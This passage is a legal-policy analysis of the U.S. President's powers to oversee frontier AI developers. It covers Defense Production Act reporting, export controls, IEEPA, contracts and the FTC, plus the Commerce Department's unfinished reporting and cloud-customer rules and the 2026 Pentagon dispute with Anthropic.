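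There is some evidence against relying on this too much. On its page about the survey regulations, BIS promises that individual responses will not affect an organization's eligibility for government funding. The promise covers companies' answers and does not clearly protect companies that refuse to answer, but it suggests that BIS did not normally see its surveys as a way to put commercial pressure on anyone.

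### The enforcement record

There appears to be no public case of the government punishing an AI company for failing to report under the order, possibly because the companies answered. The Commerce Department had collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers by September 2024, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Since the responses are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether any were late or lacked detail, or whether BIS had to press companies for them.

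The longer record of Section 705 is similar. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has conducted more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Warnings about penalties are routine. For example, Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2022) described a survey that gave microelectronics companies 60 days to respond, under threat of civil and criminal penalties. But there seems to be no public record of a prosecution for refusing a survey, though BIS may have served subpoenas without announcing them.

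The best test of the system was probably in 2011, when the Commerce Department used Section 705 to ask telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, about foreign equipment in their networks as part of a search for Chinese spying. The survey covered topics such as the discovery of "unauthorized electronic hardware". Fierce Network's *Commerce Department probed carriers over Chinese equipment security concerns* reported that two trade groups protested to the Secretary of Commerce. They objected to forcing carriers to respond when they had traditionally provided information voluntarily, and said they did not know how the government would use or share the data.

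StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2011) went further and claimed that many companies were refusing to answer, for fear that hackers would steal their responses from government networks. StrategyPage, a military news site, named no source for this, so it deserves limited weight. (Section 705(d) does address the worry about leaks by officials. Anyone who willfully discloses confidential survey answers faces the same maximum of $10,000 and a year in prison as a company official who refuses to give them.)

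The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had planned to survey about 900 companies, according to its *Supporting Statement*. Its summary of the finished study, the *National Security Assessment*, reports that 89 network operators provided information. The response rate could be higher than the 10% these figures suggest, because BIS may have sent out far fewer surveys than it planned. Fierce Network wrote of "dozens" of recipients. The *National Security Assessment* summary mentions no enforcement.

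In 2015 a member of the public commented on BIS's survey rule and claimed that the government had seized equipment from telecommunications companies in 2011 in connection with criminal charges. BIS replied that it does not seize property under the act in connection with criminal charges.

Prosecutors have used other parts of the Defense Production Act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they charged people under Title I with hoarding masks and other protective equipment. Title I has the same maximum penalty as Section 705(c), according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. The first defendant, a shopkeeper on Long Island, avoided trial by agreeing to donate equipment worth more than $450,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Long Island Man Agrees to Donate Personal Protective Equipment*. The department's *Long Island Businessmen Plead Guilty to Hoarding and Price-Gouging* reports that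 two brothers who owned a toy company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1 million in restitution. A pharmacist faced separate charges for hoarding and for lying to federal officers, according to DEA's *Licensed pharmacist charged with hoarding and price gouging of N95 masks*.

These cases show that violating the act can cost much more than $10,000 and that prosecutors will bring charges when they care enough. But they are weak evidence about AI reporting, because the defendants were small sellers who had profited from a public emergency. A prosecutor would have seen a dispute with a large AI company over an incomplete questionnaire very differently.

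### The control number

A company that refused to answer might also have had a technical defense. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to ask ten or more people the same questions. The approved form carries a control number. If a form that needs a valid number does not display one, the government may not penalize anyone for failing to answer it.

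BIS planned to meet this condition for its draft AI regulation with an existing approval, number 0694-0119, which covers its industry surveys in general and which it had also used for the telecommunications survey. A company could have argued that this approval did not cover permanent quarterly reports on AI safety, because BIS's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015) called the surveys "one-time exercises". BIS's position was that the approval covered the extra 5,000 hours. No court had to decide the question because the regulation never took effect.

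At most 15 companies were over the thresholds, so BIS might have had fewer than ten to question, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers requests to ten or more people, might not have applied at all. But the budget office's rules presume that a request to most of an industry reaches ten people, so BIS was probably wise to rely on a control number. An agency can meet this requirement fairly easily. It protects companies from unapproved questionnaires and would have been little help against a properly prepared one.

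### Companies with little reason to refuse

Some lawyers doubted that the size of the penalty mattered much. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told TIME that companies were unlikely to challenge the reporting duty in court because almost all those it could apply to were already working with the government on AI safety. Morrison Foerster likewise noted that many leading AI companies had already agreed to some voluntary disclosures. An open fight with the Commerce Department over a survey would have embarrassed these companies and gained them little.

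This explains well why BIS could get answers with such small fines, and it is consistent with what is known about the survey. But it depends on the companies staying cooperative. The penalties would have mattered most for a developer that had no government customers, whose new leaders disliked the arrangement, or that had just found something alarming in its own tests. Such a developer could also have made a bigger legal argument than a missing control number. Blanchard called the use of the Defense Production Act to compel these disclosures "very aggressive", and a company facing a subpoena could have asked a judge to rule that the act did not authorize the questions.

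## Whether the President could lawfully have gone further

Biden could probably have gone somewhat further than section 4.2 under laws that already existed. He would have needed an act of Congress to create a general licensing regime, in which nobody may train or release a large model without the government's approval. Lawyers disagree about how much the existing laws would have allowed him to do short of that.

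The fullest survey of the government's existing powers is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum by Charlie Bullock and colleagues. They asked whether the government could use existing law to track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models. Their short answer was no, but they described eleven groups of powers, several of which could do part of the job. They deliberately included uses that were unlikely to succeed, and they did not estimate the odds of any use surviving a lawsuit, because too much would depend on the details.

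These are the powers that matter most for frontier developers:

| Power | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DPA, Section 705 | Make developers report on their models | Past surveys were one-off studies of an industry |
| DPA, Title I | Send chips only to firms that meet safety conditions, or make firms do defense work before training | Its purpose is to get things produced, and nobody has used it to restrict a product for safety |
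| Export controls | Require a license to send chips or unpublished model weights abroad | Published weights are exempt, and the First Amendment may protect publication |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Block foreign dealings or attach conditions to them | It does not reach an American company serving American customers |
| Government contracts | Write safety terms into federal AI contracts | A company can give up the contracts |
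| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) powers | Sue over unfair or deceptive releases, and demand information | It works case by case and concerns harm to consumers |

### Objections to the reporting duty itself

Some critics thought Biden had already gone too far. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned whether the DPA allowed the reporting duty at all. One argument was that the act is about production, not restriction. Another was that AI is not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues seem right to call these arguments legally dubious, because a duty to report does not restrict what a company makes and Section 705 does not require an emergency.

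The history of the section gives critics more to work with. BIS's earlier surveys, such as a study of supply chains for communications technology that it finished in February 2022, each described an industry at one moment, while the order demanded reports with no end date. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in the companies. His remark binds no court, but it suggests that even the ordinary surveys once struck a President as a lot to ask. (AI was not a new subject for BIS. It had last assessed the American AI industry in 1994.)

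A company could also have argued that some of the questions didn't serve the act's purpose, since a chatbot's ability to copy itself has no obvious connection to supplying the military. The Commerce Department's point that defense suppliers already use AI is a good reason to ask about security and reliability, but a weaker reason to ask about self-replication. But Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of "national defense", so a judge would probably have accepted the connection.

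Two legal doctrines make all such predictions shakier than they would have been a decade earlier.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch can take a step of extraordinary economic or political significance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that courts are especially suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old statute.

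The reporting duty does look like a new use of an old statute, but it cost little. BIS estimated 5,000 hours a year, which at the $200 an hour assumed earlier comes to about $1 million a year for the whole industry. That sum is hard to call extraordinary, though someone could still argue that the duty was politically significant.

The other change came in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, named after a 1984 case, courts accepted any reasonable reading an agency gave to an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

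After *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, BIS could not expect a judge to adopt its reading of the DPA merely because the reading was sensible. The ruling probably did little to weaken the reporting duty, because Section 705 expressly lets the President decide what information he needs, and Congress may still grant discretion in that way. It would have been a greater obstacle if the government had tried to base a licensing power on a vague phrase.

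No company appears to have taken the reporting duty to court before Trump revoked the order.

The same section lets the President inspect a person's "premises or property" as well as demand reports, but Biden did not use the inspection power. His order did not require anyone outside a company to check what it reported. BIS could at least have tried to send inspectors to a data center, or asked to examine a model. It is unclear whether running tests on a model counts as inspecting property, and a company might have insisted on a warrant. Still, inspection was the smallest available step toward something stricter, because it required no new interpretation of the act's purpose.

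### Could the DPA have stopped a release?

Samuel Hammond and Charles Blanchard disagreed in TIME about whether the government could use the DPA to forbid a model's release as well as to demand information. Hammond, an economist who expected officials to block a dangerous model or order its deletion, argued that the government had recently used the act to make companies produce things against their will, and could also make them stop. He called the government's powers "pretty broad under the national security umbrella". Blanchard, a lawyer who called even the reporting duty "very aggressive", thought that using the act against the developer of an unsafe model "would be a stretch" and might well end in court.

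Hammond did not name a section of the act, but he must have meant Title I, which gives the President two powers. He can require companies to perform defense contracts before all their other work, and he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for the national defense. The Institute for Law & AI describes how each power might serve as a partial licensing scheme.

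In the allocation version, BIS would set safety conditions and order suppliers to deliver AI chips only to developers that met them. A developer that refused to test whether its models could help with weapons would get no new chips. It could keep using the chips it had, so the scheme would take time to constrain it.

There is also a legal obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the military cannot get what it needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips were scarce in 2023, but it would have been awkward to claim that the military could not get enough of them when the real aim was to make chatbots safer.

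In the version that uses priorities, the government would order computing work from a developer it considered unsafe, and the developer would have to finish that work before training its own model. To keep the company in the earlier example from training its chatbot, officials would have to keep a cluster at the reporting limit fully occupied for the 35 days or more that the training needed, and then start again. They would also have to pay for the work, because a priority order is a purchase. Bullock and colleagues call such a scheme "an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I" and think it unlikely.

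Both schemes would act on training, but Hammond and Blanchard were arguing about the later stage, when a developer wants to release a finished model. An allocation order could still have limited a popular chatbot, which takes many chips to run, but posting the weights online takes almost none. To forbid that, the government would have had to treat the finished model as a material or service and allocate it to nobody. The statute's wording is broad enough for a lawyer to argue this seriously, but a court that wanted clear authorization from Congress would not find it in the statute.

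Precedent helps Hammond a little more than the memorandum suggests. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power in April 2020, when it barred companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval, although Bullock and colleagues write that the power had not been used since the end of the Cold War. The export rule was a form of licensing under Title I, and it was imposed very quickly. But it was meant to get scarce goods to American hospitals, and an order against a dangerous chatbot would keep the product from everyone. The government seems never to have used the act that way.

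Blanchard therefore seems right about a lasting ban, and nothing in Title I supports Hammond's suggestion that the government could order a model's deletion. Hammond's case for a short delay is stronger. A company that defies an order under the act risks criminal penalties, so most would obey the order before challenging it in court. Even a legally weak order might have delayed a release for days or weeks during the legal dispute.

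Helen Toner, who attended a briefing before the signing, told TIME that a senior official said Biden had told his team to find every lever and pull them all. The team did not use this authority, perhaps because the government's lawyers shared Blanchard's doubts, or perhaps because nobody saw the need in 2023, when no model was known to be dangerous enough.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

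The argument about Title I became a practical matter on 24 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon did not allow the use of Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms instead.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, published an analysis the next day. A law professor at the University of Minnesota, he assumed that Hegseth meant Title I, and he called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting duty. In his view the answer depended on the exact demand:

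- If the Pentagon wanted Claude ahead of other customers, the law was settled in its favor.
- If it wanted Claude without the contractual limits, both sides had a case. The government could say that it was asking for the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold an unrestricted Claude to nobody, and that the act does not clearly let the government order a product that a company does not make. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.
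- If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude and remove its safeguards, the government's case was weaker. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and a company's choices in training may be protected speech.

This dispute was about removing safety restrictions, but much of the reasoning also applies to a President who wants to add them. Hegseth's best argument rested on the phrase that lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Biden would have needed the same phrase to make access to chips conditional on safety tests. If forcing a company to train refusals out of a model raises a free speech problem, forcing it to train them in probably does too.

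The Pentagon wanted to use a product for military purposes, which is close to what Congress had in mind in 1950. Keeping a chatbot off the market is very different, so a judge could have granted Hegseth everything he asked for and still refused to let a President do that.

Rozenshtein also notes that Hegseth did not have to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behavior. He cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge who has studied the act and wrote that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage". The same was true in 2024. If Raimondo had called a chief executive about a bad test result, both would have known that Title I existed, and neither could have been sure how a court would interpret it.

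### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA is in force as of early December 2026, but only until 11 December. Congress has always given the act an end date, and recent extensions have been short. The act lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and in December 2025 extended it again to 30 September 2026, according to the service's February 2026 update. Section 2004 of a temporary spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record, set the current end date. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the President signed the bill in early September.

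Title I and Section 705 of the Defense Production Act expire, unlike a few other parts of the act. A licensing scheme based on Title I would have lost its legal basis in the fall of 2025, whoever was President. The reporting duty would have been safer, because Section 705 lets the President keep collecting information for two years after the act ends.

*Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the administration was still spending money under the act in October 2026, including $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Subsidies don't force anyone to act, so this spending is little evidence of what the government can compel under the act. But it shows how loosely governments of both parties have come to read "national defense". If the term covers a gas pipeline, it does not seem much of a stretch for it to cover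 questions about AI models that help people find software vulnerabilities.

Congress may narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would allow Title I to be used only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A President who wanted to use it to stop a dangerous model would then have to declare an emergency. That may be a small obstacle, since Presidents had declared 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act by the time of the Institute's memorandum.

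### Export controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

Export controls come closer to real licensing than anything in the DPA. BIS keeps a list of more than 3,000 items, which can include software and data, that companies may not send abroad, or to certain countries, without its permission. BIS can also act fast. On 26 August 2022, without prior public consultation, it sent Nvidia a letter that required a license, effective immediately, to export certain chips to China and Russia, because it saw a risk of military use.

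After the chatbot in the example turned out to help with biological weapons, BIS could probably have used such a letter to stop the company from sending the weights to a customer or data center abroad. The letter would not have kept the chatbot off the market, because people who use a chatbot through a website receive its answers, not its weights, and serving American users is not exporting.

If the company had instead wanted to publish the weights for anyone to download, BIS's own regulations would have made it harder to stop. They generally do not cover "published" software, meaning software available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Somewhat perversely, a developer would therefore need a license to sell its weights to one foreign company but not to publish them worldwide.

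BIS wrote this exemption and could try to narrow it, but the Institute for Law & AI explains why that would be risky. In the 1990s the government used export rules to stop people from publishing encryption software, and courts struck the rules down as prior restraints, which are bans on speech before it happens. The courts reasoned that code written by people can be a form of expression. Model weights may be easier to restrict, because they are long lists of numbers that control what a computer does and that no human can read. That distinction seems reasonable, but legal scholars still dispute when code counts as speech, and the government could not have been confident of winning.

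BIS had another option that avoided the question of publication. A separate rule forbids Americans to "support" the making of biological weapons, and defines support to include any service that they know may assist it. A company that had just reported that its chatbot helps amateurs with pathogens would have had some trouble denying that it knew. Some lawyers have argued that this rule could reach even openly released models in some circumstances, because it controls conduct rather than software. Applying it to a general chatbot with millions of harmless users would still have been bold, because the company would have known that someone might misuse the model, but not who or when.

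The government eventually tried to require licenses for exporting model weights. In January 2025, in the last week of Biden's term, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation mainly about chip exports. It also required a license to export the weights of closed models, those whose weights are not public, if training had taken more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as in the order. BIS did not restrict published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

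No court ruled on the Diffusion Rule, so it is only a partial test of the President's authority. Its supporters had a fairly strong legal position, because the rule relied on a 2018 export control act that expressly provides for licenses, and because Congress has exempted rules under that act from most of the usual grounds for challenging a regulation. BIS had the same power in October 2023, when Biden signed the order, so the law did not prevent him from restricting exports of weights then. But the rule would not have required anyone to get permission before training a model in the United States or selling access to it there.

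### Dealings with a foreign element

Biden based the order's requirements for cloud providers on IEEPA, relying on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that Obama declared in 2015. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this was much less controversial than the use of the DPA. IEEPA lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. It does not cover the exchange of "information" and "informational materials", and nobody knows whether model weights fall under that exception.

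Bullock and colleagues suggest that the President could have required American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, and foreign developers to pass one before selling in the United States. A developer with many foreign customers would have had a strong reason to comply, and would probably not have kept a second, less safe model for Americans. This is probably the closest that existing law came to a release license for commercial models. Its weak point is that the emergency has to arise at least in large part outside the country, and a chatbot that an American company builds in California is a domestic product, even if foreigners might misuse it.

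Trump had used the act to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorize tariffs. The act lets the President "regulate" imports, and the majority reasoned that this word does not normally include the power to tax.

The ruling's own reasoning does little to undermine Biden's requirements for cloud providers. The statute authorizes the President to investigate and regulate, and requiring providers to identify foreign customers and report on them is a form of both. The statute also mentions "licenses" as one of the means the President may use, so a license requirement for foreign AI sales has a stronger basis in the text than a tariff had.

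The justices' reasoning offers less support for using an old law in a new way. Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine. He found it significant that no President had used the act for tariffs in about half a century, and he rejected any exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part, so it is not binding. Three justices thought an ordinary reading of the act was enough to decide the case, and three dissented because they thought the text allowed tariffs.

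The three dissenters, though, had all applied the doctrine in 2022 and 2023, when the Court struck down a climate rule and Biden's cancellation of student debt. In a case about a domestic licensing scheme for AI, with no foreign trade involved, the government might have faced six skeptical justices. The scheme would also have had the features that troubled Roberts, namely an old statute, a new use and large consequences for an industry.

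### Contracts and consumer protection

The President has more freedom when the government is the customer. Under the Procurement Act, he can set policies for federal purchasing, and courts have generally required only that those policies have a reasonably close connection to economy and efficiency. The Institute for Law & AI thinks an order putting safety terms into all federal AI contracts would probably survive a court challenge. Such terms could be strict, requiring a contractor, for example, to follow set practices in training and to promise not to release any sufficiently large model until an outside expert had certified it.

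Bullock and colleagues may be slightly too optimistic here. Biden had used the same act to require contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19, and several federal appeals courts refused to allow it because they saw it as a health policy that had little to do with efficient purchasing. A contract term about the safety of the AI model the government is buying has a much closer connection to purchasing, but a term covering all the company's other models would be easier to challenge.

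A developer can avoid the safety terms in a federal contract by refusing the contract. The memorandum therefore suggests forbidding contractors to do business with developers that ignore those terms. Large cloud companies would then have had to turn away such developers to keep their federal contracts, and few developers can train a frontier model without a cloud company. Bullock and colleagues call this ban "novel and aggressive" but expect that it would hold up in court. It would have resembled the order's grant condition on DNA purchases, but targeted AI developers.

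A later administration sought to use contract terms to loosen limits on the government's use of AI. In January 2026, as Rozenshtein recounts, Hegseth ordered that within 180 days all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use." His dispute with Anthropic grew out of that order.

The FTC, which protects consumers, can sue companies over "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC has used this power to develop data security rules case by case. Most of the companies it sued agreed to adopt certain security practices and accept outside audits. In several cases, the FTC also made companies delete AI models built with illegally collected data, though its reasons were far from what Hammond had in mind.

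In theory the FTC could have treated the release of a badly tested frontier model in the same way. It can act on likely harm, and against a company whose product others misuse. But the people hurt by a pathogen made with a chatbot's help would not necessarily be the chatbot's customers, and commentators have called the FTC's power an "awkward tool" for national security. Biden also could not simply order the FTC to bring a case, because it was an independent agency. The FTC can demand confidential information from companies for industry studies without accusing them of anything, which would have given the government another way to question developers if a court had struck down the order's reporting requirements.

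The remaining powers in the memorandum are more remote. The oddest is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the President, in a war or national emergency, close or take over electronic devices that can give off radio waves and could serve as a navigational aid over more than five miles. Someone could argue that this includes the computers in a data center, but no President has ever used the section, and this would be a strange first use of it.

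### What was lawful, what was arguable and what needed Congress

Several measures were clearly lawful, or close to it. Biden could survey AI developers under Section 705 of the DPA, and the permanent reporting duty was probably lawful too. He could require licenses to export chips and unpublished weights, make cloud companies report on foreign customers, and put safety terms into contracts for models the government bought. He could also have invited developers to sign a joint agreement under Section 708, which protects companies from antitrust suits over agreements that the President approves. According to the Institute for Law & AI, developers could have used such an agreement to share findings about dangerous abilities, or even to set a pace for increasing the size of training runs. The order did not use Section 708, though participation would have been voluntary and the section never expires.

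Some stronger measures were arguably lawful. Government inspectors could perhaps have tested a model under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act. A President might also have briefly blocked a release under Title I of the Act, required a safety evaluation before sales abroad, or barred federal contractors from dealing with careless developers. Each measure had some support in statutory text but no good precedent. In a real emergency, a President might reasonably have tried one and let a court decide whether it was lawful, but they would be an odd basis for a permanent system.

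Without a new law from Congress, the President could not require every American company to get approval before training or releasing a large model. He also could not set minimum safety standards for developers that took no federal money and had no foreign business, or raise the fines for failing to report.

The defense that the law allowed little more is therefore right about pre-approval, which most critics wanted, but weaker for other measures. Biden could have tried inspections, contract terms and joint agreements in October 2023 without waiting for Congress, and he could have required licenses to export model weights more than a year before BIS did.

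## The two Commerce Department rules that were never finished

Biden's clearest power was to ask companies for information, yet his administration never made the reporting duty permanent. BIS sent out one compulsory survey in January 2024. It also drafted two regulations, one on quarterly reports from American developers and one on the foreign customers of American cloud companies. Neither was final when Trump took office, so neither was legally binding.

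### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued the survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order and two days before the deadline. Raimondo had just described the plan at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), companies would have to tell the government about models trained with large amounts of computing power and their safety testing.

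BIS chose which companies received the questions. Wilson Sonsini refers only to "select companies", and BIS does not appear to have published their names, so outsiders cannot check whether it left any out.

The companies had 30 days to answer, until about 25 February. Raimondo told Reuters that she would treat a company's unwillingness to comply as a red flag. Given the size of the fines, the threat of suspicion was probably more effective than the threat of a fine.

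The survey's big limitation was that BIS conducted it only once. If a company first thought of a new model in March 2024, BIS would learn about it only by sending more questions, and it would have to know whom to ask. The draft reporting rule would have required companies to report to BIS without being asked.

### How the draft reporting rule would have worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the draft in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, 317 days after the signing and 229 days after the survey. Its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), presents the draft as a way to assess defense-relevant capabilities at the frontier of AI research. The draft covered individuals and organizations as well as businesses, so a university with a large enough cluster would also have had to report.

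The procedure had four steps:

1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, anyone above the thresholds would email BIS a notice. It had to cover any training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations, or any large computing cluster, planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer all of them. The questions had to cover the subjects listed in the order, but BIS could add others.
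3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it, and BIS could keep sending it back. If BIS only wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days, though it could ask for more time.
4. A company with no further plans would still have to confirm this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row, it could stop until it had something new to report.

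The last step would have kept a company in contact with BIS for nearly two years after its most recent large project, so BIS would not lose track of it between models.

This rule would have been a real improvement on a one-off survey. If it had been in force in 2025, and the company in the earlier example had planned to start training its chatbot on 1 August, the company would have had to mention the run in its notice of 15 April. If BIS had sent questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due by 31 May. Even with an incomplete answer, a correction and a round of clarifications, BIS could have had a full account by early July, several weeks before the training began.

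The schedule worked less well for test results. Suppose training took 35 days and ended on 5 September, and on 20 September the company's testers found that the chatbot helped amateurs with biological weapons. The next notice was due on 15 October. If BIS sent its questions that day, the company could wait until 14 November to answer, 55 days after the discovery. It could release the chatbot in the meantime without breaking the rule. The order left BIS free to tie the reporting of test results to the release date, but BIS did not do so.

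A company could also have finished a training run before its first notice about the run was due. If it decided on 16 April to begin a 35-day run on 1 May, its next notice would not have been due until July. Frontier developers usually plan such runs well ahead, so this gap would rarely have mattered, but a developer could have used it to avoid early questions.

Unlike the order, the draft left models trained mainly on biological data, which had a much lower threshold, to a separate survey, so their developers would have had no quarterly duty. It also raised the network speed that defined a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. Finally, it dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data center, which might have brought in clusters spread over several sites.

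None of this gave BIS power over training, and nothing in the draft let it tell a company to wait. The draft explains at length why the government needs the information, and mentions possible actions such as investing in the defense industry or ensuring adequate safeguards.

### Arguments over the reporting rule

BIS invited comments until 11 October 2024, especially on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds and how to store the answers, which it called "extremely sensitive".

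The Future of Life Institute proposed adding a chip registry and direct verification to the draft, but these would have required a much larger rule. BIS could not easily have included them in the final version without another round of comments, because companies could not have anticipated them from the draft.

The main objections to a reporting duty were that it was vague and that Congress had not authorized it. The draft partly addressed the vagueness with fixed dates and reply periods, but it did not define adequate testing or security. BIS could do little about the second objection except explain the connection to national defense, and that explanation takes up much of the document. It would not have persuaded anyone who thought the DPA did not cover AI safety.

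Cost was a weaker objection, because the few companies above the thresholds were all large.

### The cloud customer rule

The other draft rule originated in Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order required the Commerce Department to write rules for American companies that rent out computing power. The White House (2021) told Congress that the order was based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and dealt with malicious cyber activity from abroad. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could identify them.

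The department asked for ideas in September 2021 but published no draft until 29 January 2024, three years after Trump's order and 91 days after Biden's, which added the part about AI. The draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), had three main parts.

*Customer identification.* Every American provider would have needed a written program for identifying its customers. The provider would have had to collect contact, payment and login details from every customer and verify the identity of the foreign ones. If a customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. The provider would have had to keep these records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and certify its program to the department every year. Foreign resellers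 would have needed similar programs, and an American provider that learned a reseller was not running one would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

This part would have affected many companies that had never trained a model, because its definition of a cloud service included free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks. It did not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

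The draft rule would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers' AI training runs, as Biden's order had directed. A provider could not escape this duty by deliberately avoiding the facts, because the draft counted that as "knowledge". But providers would have had to report little beyond the order's minimum, and nothing about how the customer protected the model or whether anyone had tested it. The government would have learned little more than, for example, that a French company was training a very large model in Virginia.

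The Secretary of Commerce could have ordered providers to refuse or put conditions on accounts for particular foreign persons or for people in a particular country. She would first have had to investigate, consult other departments and find reasonable grounds to link the person or country to malicious cyber activity. The restriction would have taken effect 30 days after she published her decision.

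This was the only power in either draft to cut off anyone's access to computing, and it could not be used against an American developer. Even abroad, training a large model was not enough to justify a restriction. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in its announcement that the draft put "foreign malicious cyber actors on notice", which fairly describes its purpose.

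An American cloud company that deliberately hid a foreign customer's training run would also have risked much heavier penalties than an American developer that hid its own. Under IEEPA, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### What cloud companies and others objected to

The department received 21 comments on its 2021 request. They predate the boom in large models and do not discuss AI training, but they show what the dispute over customer identification was about.

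Many commenters supported keeping records on foreign customers and wanted the rule to cover a wide range of services, to catch as many hackers as possible. Some urged the department not to grant exemptions, arguing that they would defeat the rule's purpose. Others wanted exemptions for providers with good security, or for services that hackers rarely used.

The opponents argued that the checks would not work, since people skilled enough to break into a company's network can also get past an identity check. They also argued that the checks would be expensive, and that the threat of restrictions would send foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. If both objections are right, the rule would have driven away honest customers while keeping dishonest ones. I expect the first objection is weaker for AI training than for hacking, though, because a customer who rents thousands of chips for weeks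 is much harder to disguise than one who rents a single server.

The department made some concessions to the critics. It dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, let providers design their own checks according to risk, and offered exemptions to those with good security practices. It also expected to give providers a year to comply.

### Why BIS ran out of time

BIS does not appear to have explained publicly why it finished neither rule, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The dates help a little.

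| Date | Event | Days since signing |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2024 | BIS issues the survey | 88 |
| 29 January 2024 | BIS publishes the cloud customer draft | 91 |
| 29 April 2024 | Comments on the cloud draft close | 182 |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes the reporting draft | 317 |
| 11 October 2024 | Comments on the reporting draft close | 347 |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the election | 372 |
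| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | 448 |

The duty to take comments explains only part of the delay. The comment period for the reporting rule lasted 30 days. BIS then had 101 days before the revocation to consider the comments and send the final text for White House review, which would have been difficult but possible. The longer delay was the 229 days between the survey and the draft. BIS later called the survey a pilot, so it may have wanted to read the answers before writing a permanent rule, which would have been a sensible reason to wait.

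A shortage of staff is another plausible explanation, although BIS wrote other complicated rules in the same period. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) mentions one from December 2024 on foreign-made chip tools and another from January 2025 on vetting chip designers. BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule that January. All three were interim final rules, which an agency can put into effect before revising them in response to comments. BIS evidently had staff who could write rules quickly and assigned them to export controls.

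Another problem with the cloud rule was that a new office would have had to oversee identity checks across the whole American cloud industry. The rule would have joined the regulations of a Commerce office for technology supply chains. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes that office as having been "nascent" until recently.

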